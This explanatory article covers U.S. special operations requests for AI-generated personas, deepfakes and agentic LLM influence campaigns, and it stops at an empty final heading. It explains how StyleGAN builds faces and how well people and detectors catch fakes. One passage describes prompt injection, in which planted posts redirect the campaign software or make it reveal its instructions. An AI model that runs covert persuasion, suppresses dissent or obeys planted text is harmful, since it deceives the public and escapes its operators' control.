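# U.S. Special Operations Command's pursuit of AI-generated online personas and influence operations

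## Special Operations Command, its influence work and how it asks for technology

U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM) is the headquarters that equips and coordinates American special operations forces. It sits at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida. Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) is the part of SOCOM responsible for its most secret missions. Between them the two commands have asked industry for software that would create invented people for use online, produce deepfakes (images, video or recordings that machine learning has made or altered so that they pass for real) and automate influence campaigns abroad. Three articles on one American news site brought the requests to wide notice:

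- 6 March 2023: the journalist Sam Biddle's first report came out, alongside the document behind it, The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023).
- 17 October 2024: the second report was The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users*.
- 25 August 2025: the third came from Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*.

All three articles are about SOCOM's requests. There is much less evidence about whether it has bought anything in response, or whether anyone has used it.

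Special operations have long included messaging aimed at foreign audiences, which the U.S. military calls Military Information Support Operations (MISO) and formerly called psychological operations, or psyops. SOCOM lists MISO among its core missions, along with counterterrorism, direct action and unconventional warfare. In Korea, Vietnam and Kuwait, MISO often meant dropping leaflets to confuse enemy soldiers or urge them to surrender, according to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon set up front news outlets, paid prominent local figures and sometimes funded television soap operas. By 2010 the military was using fake social media accounts.

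SOCOM's role in influence work extends beyond its own operations. John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer who has served as a legal adviser within JSOC, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that SOCOM is the Pentagon's joint proponent and coordinating authority for internet-based information operations. A joint proponent looks after a field for all the services. A coordinating authority can require other commands to consult it but cannot compel them to agree. Regional headquarters can therefore run their own online campaigns. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which oversees operations in the Middle East and Central Asia, has done so.

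The work of SOCOM and CENTCOM has overlapped for years. Around 2008, SOCOM launched the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a set of foreign-language news websites for readers in the Middle East, Central Asia and South Asia. According to *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026), the early sites openly acknowledged their military sponsor. Congress nominally ended the funding in 2014, but the sites appear to have continued under new names with CENTCOM as their sponsor, usually acknowledged in a statement tucked away on an "About" page. The original contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, appears again in the later history.

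### From a published need to a working tool

The March 2023 article was based on a broad agency announcement, a standing public invitation to propose research on listed needs. SOCOM first posted the announcement, numbered USSOCOM-BAAST-2020, in April 2020. Companies, universities, laboratories and individuals may respond. The listed needs include sensors, radios and foldable electric motorcycles. In the February 2023 version, the entry on MISO takes up part of one page out of 23. The announcement is not a contract and does not commit SOCOM to buying anything.

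Firms submit proposals in stages. In the version of the process that The Intercept published, a firm begins with a "quad chart", a one-page summary in four parts: what the technology does and why special forces need it, who would build it, what it would cost each year, and when it would be ready. The firm may add a page of technical detail. SOCOM plans to review the charts in about 30 days, then give the firms it selects 30 days to write a white paper of up to five pages, excluding the cover, chart and schedule. The white paper sets out the technical approach, the risks, the team and a rough cost estimate. About 30 days later, SOCOM invites full proposals from the firms whose papers it prefers, after which it may make an award.

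Reviewers judge relevance, technical merit, schedule and the availability of funds. In judging technical merit, they give the most weight to the chance that the work will move into an acquisition programme, which they measure by whether the result has a formal requirement and a budget. The criteria end with a warning that higher priorities within the command "may preclude awards".

SOCOM is looking here for immature technology that can reach its forces within five to seven years. It asks for work between levels 2 and 6 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technology readiness. At level 2 there is an idea for an application, perhaps with no proof or detailed analysis behind it. At level 4 the basic components work together in a laboratory, and at level 6 a representative prototype is tested in a relevant environment. Projects should cost $3 million to $15 million in total and take 24 to 60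 months to reach level 6, though a firm can argue for an exception. SOCOM planned one round of evaluation for June to August 2023. A project that won funding at the end of that round and kept to these terms would have reached level 6 between the second half of 2025 and the second half of 2028, when it would still have been a prototype some way from entering service.

A document like this is good evidence of intent, because people with authority over SOCOM's research money publicly stated a need and invited others to meet it. Tramazzo took the March 2023 article as the first confirmation that the U.S. military is actively exploring deepfakes to influence and deceive foreign audiences, and found that "not entirely scandalous" in a command that usually acts as the military's technological pathfinder. The document does not establish that a firm responded, that SOCOM paid for anything, that the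 result worked or that anyone used it. The lack of later news does not prove that nothing followed, because the announcement has a separate channel for classified submissions and SOCOM also buys through other routes.

No award for deepfake or persona software under USSOCOM-BAAST-2020 is publicly known. The federal notice, USSOCOM's *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* (2023), lists changes of contracting officer, revised sections and new evaluation dates, but no winners. One related public contract came from a different Pentagon office. In November 2024 the Combating Terrorism Technical Support Office (CTTSO), which now has another name, listed an $854,000 award to the company National Security Innovations for prototype software to help planners prepare and assess influence and deterrence operations. The stated purpose does not mention invented people.

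SOCOM has not replaced the announcement. The notice's descriptive text still gives the original closing date of 31 December 2025, but SOCOM revised the closing-date section in October 2024, and the later listing, USSOCOM's *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* (2025), has a response deadline of 29 October 2029. A seventh amendment, with extensive changes, took effect on 1 August 2025. DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, reported that SOCOM's mid-2025 revision added an interest in agentic AI to a passage about unmanned systems. Agentic AI is software that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human instruction. In slides for SOF Week 2026, an annual industry convention, SOCOM still directed firms to the same announcement. By then it had also opened a second route, USSOCOM's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), which lasts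 two years and accepts papers only in response to specific calls.

### The accounts that Meta and Twitter removed in 2022

The military was already using invented people online before the first of the three articles appeared. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed two overlapping sets of accounts for breaking their rules against manipulation. Both companies then gave data to Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group. Their study, *Unheard Voice* (2022), covered almost five years of covert campaigns that supported the United States and its allies and opposed Russia, China and Iran.

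Meta's share was 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Twitter's share included 146 accounts and 299,566 tweets, and Twitter added 24 more accounts the day before publication. The Twitter figures overstate the covert effort because they include accounts linked to the openly American Trans-Regional Web Initiative. The researchers sorted the covert accounts into four groups, aimed at Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East.

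The methods were ordinary. In the Central Asian group, invented people in Europe and Central Asia acted as administrators of ten sham news outlets and posted the outlets' articles in existing discussion groups. The Iranian group included supposed teachers and political analysts, often women, who mixed politics with poetry and photographs of Persian food. The accounts had obvious flaws. Those in three of the groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, a sign of automation or very close coordination, and some of the Russian-language articles were word-for-word translations from English that didn't sound native.

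The researchers judged that several profile pictures were probably made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, until the fakes become hard to spot. Generators of this kind tend to put the eyes in the same place in every picture. When the researchers laid one persona's portrait over two sample GAN images from elsewhere, the eyes lined up. Other profile pictures were cruder. One was a doctored photograph of a Puerto Rican actor, and another came from a dating website.

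The posts drew little attention. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the U.S. military. Two videos from the sham Central Asian outlets were exceptions, drawing hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols and the other about an Uzbek farmer who grew fruit in the desert. A realistic face evidently did little to win an audience, although it is impossible to separate the effect of the faces from that of clumsy writing and dull material using these figures.

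In August 2022 neither Twitter nor Meta named a sponsor for the covert campaigns. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described their origin as unclear, but noted that the fake accounts repeatedly shared articles from CENTCOM-sponsored websites. That November Meta (2022) reported links to "individuals associated with the US military" who had tried to hide their identities, and said most of the posts had drawn little or no engagement from authentic communities. The Intercept has since attributed the network to CENTCOM outright, which goes further than Meta's statement. These findings do not show that SOCOM ran the network.

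### The campaign against China's Covid vaccine

Special operations officers were more directly involved in a second campaign, which Reuters revealed in June 2024 after interviewing more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors, analysts and academics. It ran from the spring of 2020 to mid-2021. In the Philippines, fake accounts posing as Filipinos disparaged Chinese face masks and test kits, and then Sinovac's vaccine, the first to become available there. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that matched descriptions given by former military officials. Almost all dated from the summer of 2020 and centred on the slogan #Chinaangvirus, Tagalog for "China is the virus". X removed them after Reuters asked about them.

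The military's fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts, or whether the campaign caused deaths by discouraging vaccination. Its report does not mention AI-generated faces, so the campaign is evidence of what the military was willing to do with fake identities but provides little evidence about the technology.

General Jonathan Braga, then head of Special Operations Command Pacific, pushed for the plan, according to three former Pentagon officials. He turned to psychological-warfare soldiers and contractors at MacDill. At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to stir up fear or anger. In earlier years their objections might have stopped the plan, because in peacetime the Pentagon needed embassy officials to approve psychological operations in their country. But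 in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department when they targeted China or Russia.

CENTCOM ran its own version in Central Asia and the Middle East, using the claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and were therefore forbidden under Islamic law. X used IP addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to CENTCOM and its contractors in Tampa. Facebook had warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that Facebook staff could easily identify the military's accounts. The military replied that many of the accounts were used for counterterrorism and promised to stop the Covid messaging, but the messaging continued. The National Security Council ordered an end to it in spring 2021, but Reuters found deceptive Covid posts from that summer.

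A senior Pentagon official acknowledged that the military had secretly spread propaganda to disparage China's vaccine in the developing world but gave no details. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the military uses social media to counter "malign influence attacks" on the United States and its allies, and pointed to China's false claims that Americans had spread Covid. Special Operations Command declined to comment.

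An internal review began in late 2021 and intensified after the Stanford researchers flagged some of the same accounts. The Pentagon has since withdrawn parts of Esper's order, and commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the countries they target. A person with direct knowledge of the review said it found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors and that General Dynamics had not done enough to hide where the accounts came from. More convincing personas would help hide the origin of such accounts, but nothing public connects the review with SOCOM's later requests. In February 2024, General Dynamics won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

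Some more recent work relies less on disguise. DiResta, who co-wrote the 2022 study, has identified seven news websites that appear to descend from the Trans-Regional Web Initiative and seem to reach readers through paid advertising instead of fake followers. Posts from their main X accounts have drawn more than 67 million views in total. General Dynamics, a military contractor, is running Google advertisements for all seven sites, but this does not prove which command, if any, directs them. At least one of the sites has used an AI-generated newscaster on Instagram.

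## The 2024 request for AI-generated people

JSOC's request for AI-generated people takes up less than two pages of a 76-page list of technologies that the command wanted in 2024. The Intercept reported the request that October. The entry, *User-Generated Content Support (Imagery, Video, and Voice)*, is item 651.1 in the category "Advanced Analytics", and its lead organisation is "INTEL", presumably JSOC's intelligence staff. JSOC wants technology that can "generate convincing online personas" for social media platforms, networking sites and other online content. The only use it gives is gathering information from public online forums, which special operations forces might do from an austere site, a tactical operations centre or a base in the rear.

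This list is further from a purchase than SOCOM's broad agency announcement. In JSOC's *2023 Technology Interest Items List* (2023), a notice about the previous edition, the command said it wanted to "inform and influence industry's internal investment decisions" and did not expect to award contracts as an immediate result. It had prepared a secret list and an unclassified subset. On 22 October 2024, five days after the article, USSOCOM's *2024 Joint Capability and Technology Engagement (JCTE)* (2024) invited proposals on 17 items from an unclassified list released in September, apparently the same one. Item 651.1 was not among the 17. SOCOM committed no money to any item and still described the full list as a valid reference. It did not explain its selection, so the omission does not show that JSOC had lost interest in personas. For JSOC's *SOF Modernization Industry Engagement (SMIE)* (2025),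 a July 2025 event, the command shared its problem statements with firms only over classified networks, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included personas.

### What JSOC asked for

JSOC sets a threshold, the minimum performance it would accept, and an objective, the performance it hopes for, for each part of the product. The text of the published scan contains errors. For example, "20/30" appears several times where JSOC almost certainly wrote "2D/3D", because the same row spells out two-dimensional and three-dimensional imagery.

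| Requirement | Threshold | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Facial images | Five packages that withstand scrutiny by machines and social media platforms, with additional photos within 72 hours | Ten packages that withstand both machine and human scrutiny, with additional photos on demand; five more packages "on the shelf", available within 72 hours |
| "Selfie" video | Five packages with 360-degree selfie capability that withstand scrutiny by machines and platforms | Ten packages that withstand both machine and human scrutiny; five more on the shelf, available within 72 hours |
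| Surroundings | Environments and landscapes in 360 degrees (the opening words are missing from the scan) | Artificial environments and landscapes, plus recreations of real landscapes, in 360 degrees |
| Sound | Audio layers specific to each 3D or 360-degree video | Video-specific audio layers within 72 hours |

Suppose an intelligence unit wants an invented woman of about 30 who appears to live in a particular port city. The unit would specify characteristics such as her age, gender and ethnicity. The supplier would return pictures of a human-looking face that belongs to no real person. The pictures would have to show her from every angle, with several expressions, in light ranging from full sun to dusk and candlelight, and in both colour and black and white. On request, the supplier would add photographs good enough for a government identity document. If the unit later needed another picture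 of her, the supplier would have to provide it within 72 hours to meet the threshold requirement, or on demand to meet the objective requirement.

The selfie video would use the same face and look as if she had shot it herself. JSOC does not define "360-degree" here. It could mean that viewers see her head from all sides, or that the camera can turn to show everything around her. Either way, the supplier would also build a landscape that surrounds her. JSOC wants this environment to be "undetectable by social media algorithms". A made-up street would apparently meet the threshold, while the objective would require the supplier to recreate a real place, such as the city's waterfront.

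The video also needs sound that suits the place, such as traffic or harbour noise. None of the four requirements mentions speech, although the title includes the word "Voice". JSOC also does not ask for the woman's name, life story, friends or posts, which somebody else would have to supply before she could pass for a forum member.

JSOC describes faces and videos that withstand both machine and human scrutiny, but its thresholds mention only machines and platforms. The Intercept's opening sentence, about fake internet users so convincing that neither humans nor computers could detect them, fairly describes what JSOC hopes for, but not the minimum it would accept.

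### How StyleGAN makes a face

JSOC specifies StyleGAN "or similar technology" for the faces, so a supplier could use something newer. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, the kind of image generator that produced several profile pictures in the network of accounts that Meta and Twitter removed in 2022. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Nvidia researchers Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) trained it on portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

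To make a face, the software draws 512 random numbers. An eight-layer network converts them into another 512 numbers, which act as a recipe for the picture. The image always starts from the same 4-by-4 grid. Eighteen more layers enlarge and refine it, two at each size, up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. In each layer the recipe makes particular visual features stronger or weaker:

adjusted feature = scale × (feature − mean) ÷ standard deviation + offset

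The software calculates the mean and standard deviation from the feature's own values across the image, and takes the scale and offset from the recipe. Each layer cancels the previous layer's scaling, so changing the recipe in one layer mostly affects one aspect of the picture. The software also adds random noise at every layer, which determines small details such as skin pores and the position of individual hairs.

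Karras and colleagues showed what the layers control by generating two faces and copying part of one recipe into the other. The coarsest layers carried over the pose, general hairstyle, face shape and any glasses. The middle layers carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The finest layers mainly carried over the colour scheme and texture.

From 2019, anyone could get an AI-generated face from the website This Person Does Not Exist. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) reports that deceptive campaigns widely used the site until researchers and attentive users learned to spot the recurring errors in its pictures.

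### Keeping one person the same

JSOC wants more than a single profile picture of each person, but the original StyleGAN does not readily produce many pictures of the same person. Changing only the noise moves the hairs but leaves the face and pose the same, while a new random recipe produces a different person. Copying part of a recipe does not work either, because the layers that turn the head also change the shape of the face.

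Researchers who create artificial faces to train face-recognition software have measured this difficulty, because they need varied pictures of each invented person. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, compared five artificial collections with one of real photographs, each containing 10,000 identities. They used a face-recognition network to measure how closely the pictures of each supposed person matched. The artificial collections varied about as much in age, expression and head angle as the real one, but most were markedly worse at preserving identity. Some pictures filed under one person appeared to show people of different genders or races. DigiFace preserved identity best of the artificial collections, but its people were too hard to tell apart. *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025) describes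 a similar trade-off. One existing method produced mainly frontal faces, while another varied the pictures more but occasionally changed a person's apparent gender.

Both papers also present methods that do better. Wu and colleagues give their generator a numerical description of the person's identity and control the angle of the head separately. But they made their pictures to train software, at only 112 pixels square, so the results do not show that the method would produce a convincing social media profile.

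General-purpose tools have also improved. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* tested new pictures of well-known people made with ChatGPT. The researchers suspect that the tool works best for the most famous people because its training data probably contained more photographs of them. An invented woman has no such photographs, but viewers also have no real face to compare her with, so her pictures only need to match one another. This is harder in video, because her face has to stay the same as she moves and its lighting has to match the background.

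### How well people and software recognise the fakes

Most recent experiments test one portrait or clip at a time, so they give only a rough idea of how JSOC's personas would fare. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 adults on faces from five generators. Each participant saw fakes from one generator and an equal number of real photographs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before any training, people who judged single pictures were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2 (the second version of Nvidia's software), 65% with StyleGAN3, between 75% and 82% with pictures made through GPT-5, and 88% to 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

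Images from the family of generators that JSOC named were therefore the hardest to recognise as fake, even though that family was the oldest. Guo and colleagues think people notice the overly polished look of the newer pictures. The choice of real photographs may also have contributed. They came from the Flickr collection that Nvidia's researchers had assembled for StyleGAN, so StyleGAN's output probably resembled them more closely than the other fakes did. Brief training on a particular generator raised accuracy from 58% to 68% for StyleGAN2 and from 82% to 94% for GPT-5. When 342 of the participants returned five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly.

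Other results for portraits vary widely. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 people to judge 20 portraits each, from a pool of 70 photographs, 70 ChatGPT-4o pictures and 70 from Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%, and older people and those using phones scored lower. But two-thirds of the pool was artificial, so calling every picture a fake could have scored about 67%. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), average accuracy on portraits was only 54%, and participants needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than chance. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that 283 people with exceptional face-recognition ability were better at spotting GAN faces than 381 people with typical ability.

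People also struggle to tell real video from AI-generated video. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), viewers watched 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips of historical, film and nature scenes and were right 60% of the time. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events* (2026), 20 reviewers labelled clips "real", "uncertain" or "generated". They recognised 60.3% of the generated clips overall but 52.9% of those from closed commercial models, and they wrongly called 22.8% of the real clips generated. Neither study tested selfies or several videos of the same invented person.

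Detection software does much worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video and 45% lower for images than on earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one open-source method to 81% accuracy on the same test, close to the leading commercial detector's 82%. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure* (2026) again described detectors that score well on standard tests and fail on material from the internet.

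In these studies, the best detectors scored higher than untrained people on StyleGAN faces, although the test images were different. The results do not clearly support, for single portraits, what JSOC's thresholds imply, which is that machines are easier to fool than people. Platforms can also use evidence other than the pictures, as X did when it traced fake accounts to CENTCOM.

### Collection and influence

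JSOC's stated purpose is to collect intelligence, whereas an influence operation aims to change what people believe or do. The entry does not mention persuasion or ask for software to write posts or run accounts. Automated messaging appears in a separate SOCOM document, which Biddle reported in August 2025. The Intercept quoted JSOC's stated purpose and noted that JSOC did not explain it further. But a reader could easily conclude that JSOC had asked for a propaganda tool, because the article also discussed the 2022 network, the campaign against China's vaccine and SOCOM's 2023 interest in deepfakes for influence operations.

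The quantities also suggest that JSOC wants a few detailed identities. Ten packages plus five held in stock would make 15 invented people, whereas Reuters linked hundreds of accounts to the vaccine campaign in the Philippines. A bot network needs many cheap accounts, and candlelit pictures of each persona would add little to it. That much detail makes more sense for a persona whom a few people will examine closely. However, JSOC does not say whether the figures are totals or amounts per order, so repeat orders could produce many more.

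Anyone can read an open web page without a persona, but one becomes useful when a forum requires an account, or when the person gathering information wants to ask questions, enter a private group or befriend a member. JSOC mentions none of these activities, though selfie videos would be of little help to someone who only reads.

The Intercept also suggested that SOCOM "may be interested in thwarting" the identity checks of many government services, which ask applicants to upload a selfie video to prove that they are real. This is an inference from the request for selfie videos and photographs of identity-document quality. It is plausible, but the only checks JSOC mentions are those of social media platforms, and a plain, well-lit photograph could equally be used on a professional profile.

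The stated purpose does not limit how the technology could be used. The same face, video and background would work for gathering information or spreading claims, and an operator who has gained a group's trust by asking questions through a persona can later use that trust to spread a claim. The concerns about official deception that Heidy Khlaaf and Daniel Byman raised in the article therefore apply to both uses.

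Others have already used detailed invented people for persuasion. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that used false-front journalists and a think tank. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operations planted propaganda in media outlets worldwide. OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, the first time it had reported influence campaigns it considered high-impact. The Iranian operation also posted comments in bulk, combining a few developed characters with the mass activity that JSOC's entry leaves out.

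## The requests for deepfake messaging and automated influence campaigns

SOCOM requested messaging technology twice, once before JSOC's list and once after it. In the announcement that The Intercept published in 2023, it sought deepfakes and better ways to learn what an audience would accept. In the 2025 document, it sought software that could run much of an influence campaign by itself.

### What SOCOM asked for in 2023

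The 2023 request is paragraph 4.3.1.4 of the broad agency announcement. SOCOM put it under "Next Generation Effects", alongside directed-energy weapons, electronic warfare and offensive hacking tools. It wanted technology for influence operations, "digital deception", communication disruption and "disinformation campaigns", for small units in the field and for larger operations. The wording and the heading suggest that SOCOM meant to wage disinformation campaigns rather than detect them.

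Three requests follow, all for use in "peer/near peer" environments, which in Pentagon usage chiefly means competition or war with China or Russia:

- **Public data:** a way to collect information from social media, local news and other open sources, which MISO staff would use to shape their operations and messages.
- **Deepfakes:** a next generation of "deep fake" or similar technology, to produce messages and influence people through "non-traditional channels".
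- **Household devices:** a way to "takeover" Internet of Things devices, such as internet-connected cameras, speakers and televisions, and collect data from local people. MISO staff would sift the data to find out which messages might be popular, then write messages to suit.

The request for public data was the least new. General Kenneth Tovo of Army Special Operations Command told a Senate committee in April 2018 that SOCOM had already fielded tools to analyse social media and follow trends in opinion.

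SOCOM does not define "non-traditional channels" in its deepfake request. Elsewhere in the announcement it asks for small drones and ground vehicles that can carry radio and television transmitters, loudspeakers and holographic projectors, so it may have had more than social media in mind. It also does not specify whether the deepfakes would show real people or invented ones. At the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a crude deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy ordering his troops to surrender circulated online. A real leader can publicly deny a fake of that kind, but a deepfake of an invented person has no real subject to deny it.

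The request concerning household devices is the most intrusive of the three, because SOCOM wants to collect from "local populaces" and does not limit collection to soldiers or officials. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023), CIA files that WikiLeaks published in 2017 revealed a roughly similar ability to hijack devices in the home.

SOCOM probably wrote the MISO paragraph some months before the date on the published copy, which is Amendment 3, dated 15 February 2023. The Intercept reported that SOCOM added the MISO section in October 2022, which is consistent with the date of Amendment 2, 18 October 2022. The official record of changes also supports the earlier date. It lists updates in Amendment 3 only to section 3, on the closing date, and section 5, on how to submit proposals, and the MISO paragraph is in section 4.

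### The automated campaign SOCOM described in 2025

SOCOM's commanders had wanted AI for this work since at least 2020, when General Richard Clarke, then head of SOCOM, said information operations would need machine learning tools to understand how an adversary and a population were thinking. The 2025 document appears to be a later version of the same announcement, since it covers technology SOCOM wanted within five to seven years and still includes the request for deepfakes.

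The new request goes much further than understanding an audience. SOCOM complains that online discussion moves too fast for service members to keep up, and it hopes a program could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". It wants an agentic system or a group of large language models (the type of AI behind ChatGPT) "with specialized roles". In such a group, each model has its own instructions and passes its work to the next. One might sort posts, another draft replies and a third check the drafts against the campaign's aims.

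Suppose SOCOM wanted people in a coastal country to welcome a visit by American warships. From the passages that Biddle quotes, the software would work roughly like this:

1. It collects online posts and comments about the visit.
2. It analyses them, for example to find which objections are spreading and who is spreading them.
3. It replies to posts with messages that suit the campaign's objectives, and tries to "suppress dissenting arguments".
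4. It produces source material for friendly messages to cite, such as an article about the money sailors spent in port last time.
5. If a local journalist calls the campaign American propaganda, it looks into the journalist's "profiles, networks, and systems" and uses what it finds to write a message aimed at that journalist.

People's responses would then give the software more posts to read, and the cycle could start again.

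SOCOM also wants to use simulated people to plan and rehearse campaigns. Some would serve as staff, with the skills, personality traits and cultural background that a team needs. They would help devise a campaign and then test it on replicas of the individuals and groups it was meant to influence. SOCOM ultimately wants models of "entire societies" on which its planners can try out scenarios.

In a simple version, planners would give a language model a description of, say, a 50-year-old fisherman with strong views on foreign bases, and ask how he would react to a message. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions and several versions of the message would produce something like an opinion poll. But the answers would depend on what the model had learned about the country. Emerson Brooking, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and a former Pentagon adviser,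 told Biddle that officials working on a complex, little-studied country may lean heavily on an AI that will probably tell them what they already want to hear. Planners could detect such an error only by comparing the simulation with real people's reactions.

Several of SOCOM's terms could cover either ordinary or aggressive methods. "Suppress" might mean winning an argument, burying it under other posts or getting an account removed. "Source material" might be an accurate fact sheet or an invented news report. Reading a critic's public profile requires no special access, but getting into the critic's "systems" sounds like hacking. It is unclear from the quoted passages whether the messages would reveal their American origin or whether the software would post through invented people. The software could use personas like those JSOC wanted, but no public document connects the two requests.

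SOCOM has said that it requires human oversight of all its AI tools, without specifying which decisions a person would make. Staff could set the objectives, review simulation results before launch, approve each piece of source material, and decide whether the software may look into a particular critic. They could also approve every reply, but that would be hard to reconcile with SOCOM's complaint that people are too slow. Approving themes and limits in advance and letting the software write within them would be more practical.

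Review matters partly because outsiders could hijack the software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Biddle that researchers had shown how easily people can compromise and divert agentic AI. She warned that opponents might take over SOCOM's campaigns, or that the system might produce material nobody intended.

The software SOCOM describes would be particularly vulnerable to planted instructions because it would read posts that opponents can write. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so it can follow a sentence in the material as if it were an instruction. An opponent who suspected automation could write a post telling the software to reveal its instructions or praise the other side. Having a person check each reply would catch most of the results, but it would make the campaign much slower.

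### What has appeared in practice

There is no public evidence that SOCOM has this system. Since 2018 it has run the Joint Military Information Support Operations Web Operations Center, which coordinates psychological operations online and might use such a system. The U.S. military has also used simpler AI tools on news websites.

One such site is La Tilde, which publishes in Spanish and English for readers in Latin America. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* drew attention to it in June 2026, when it still seemed unfinished. The site ran articles about personal finance alongside praise for American military operations, including the one that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Its subdomains pointed to planned editions for Ecuador, El Salvador, Guyana, Honduras, Jamaica, Panama and Peru.

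La Tilde discloses its funding on its "About" page, which readers have to reach through a small link at the bottom of the site. The page describes La Tilde as the product of an international media organisation "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government" and does not mention the military.

The evidence linking La Tilde to special operations comes from one unnamed defence official, who told The Intercept that it is a messaging platform for Special Operations Command South, which carries out special forces missions in Central and South America and the Caribbean. Asked about the command's role, its spokesman sent the text of the "About" page and declined to comment further. U.S. Southern Command, the regional military headquarters, said that it "does not fund, operate, or have any official association with La Tilde". That denial covers only Southern Command, so the official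 could still be right if the money and direction came through special operations channels. Without a contract or a second source, the attribution is plausible but unconfirmed.

The evidence that La Tilde uses AI is stronger for its pictures than for its articles. Several image file names contain "Antpack", the name of a Colombian marketing firm that designed the site as a subcontractor. The Intercept traced those files to the image generator Midjourney. Other file names include part of the prompt. One picture shows the White House portico with columns missing.

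The Intercept ran text from La Tilde through Pangram, a detection service, which classed several articles in both languages as partly or entirely machine-written. Such detectors estimate how closely a passage resembles language model output. They sometimes flag human writing, an error that the site's bland style may make more likely. La Tilde gives no bylines and says it employs dozens of freelancers, so outsiders cannot easily check who wrote each article.

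Even if a language model wrote every article on La Tilde, the site would do only a small part of what SOCOM requested in 2025. It can publish articles for others to cite, but nobody has reported that it answers people's posts, profiles its critics or tests messages on simulated readers.

The seven apparent successors to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative that DiResta identified seem to rely on advertising. The most widely seen was Entorno Diario, a site for Latin America that closed after a little over two years. Its Spanish-language account on X drew hundreds of thousands or even millions of views for some posts, then fell to almost none. An English account with similar content received 2,426 views across 135 posts. X has no comprehensive public archive of advertisements, so DiResta had to infer that someone had paid to promote the Spanish posts. She found more direct evidence on Meta's platforms,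 which had active advertisements for five of the seven sites. Some targeted particular countries or Ukrainian regions, and Meta had flagged several for lacking a required disclaimer.

Entorno Diario gained more than 56 million views from 227 posts, apparently without the kind of fake accounts that had helped the 2022 network so little. DiResta found no obvious botnet, and the replies seemed to come from real people. But she could not verify 31 of the sites' 55 bylines, so some of the writers may have been invented.

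Entorno Diario slanted its coverage through selection and framing, and did not depend on invented stories. DiResta checked 42 of its promoted articles and found one major factual error, which confused two criminal groups, the Gulf Clan and the Gulf Cartel. About 70% of 553 recovered articles mentioned China, and none seemed to portray its activities in Latin America favourably.

Readers were often suspicious. Twenty-four people asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to check Entorno Diario's claims, and one asked who was paying to promote a post. But DiResta found only one person across the network of sites who correctly identified the U.S. government as the funder. In the replies DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed individual claims but never named the sponsor.

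Other countries have come closer to the automation SOCOM wants. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, September 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts and fill them with false political posts. The agents ran on freely available Chinese models and handled every stage with little human help, according to U.S. officials and security researchers. The campaigns were crude, but they show that the technology for the posting stages of SOCOM's plan already exists.

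### Whether such campaigns work

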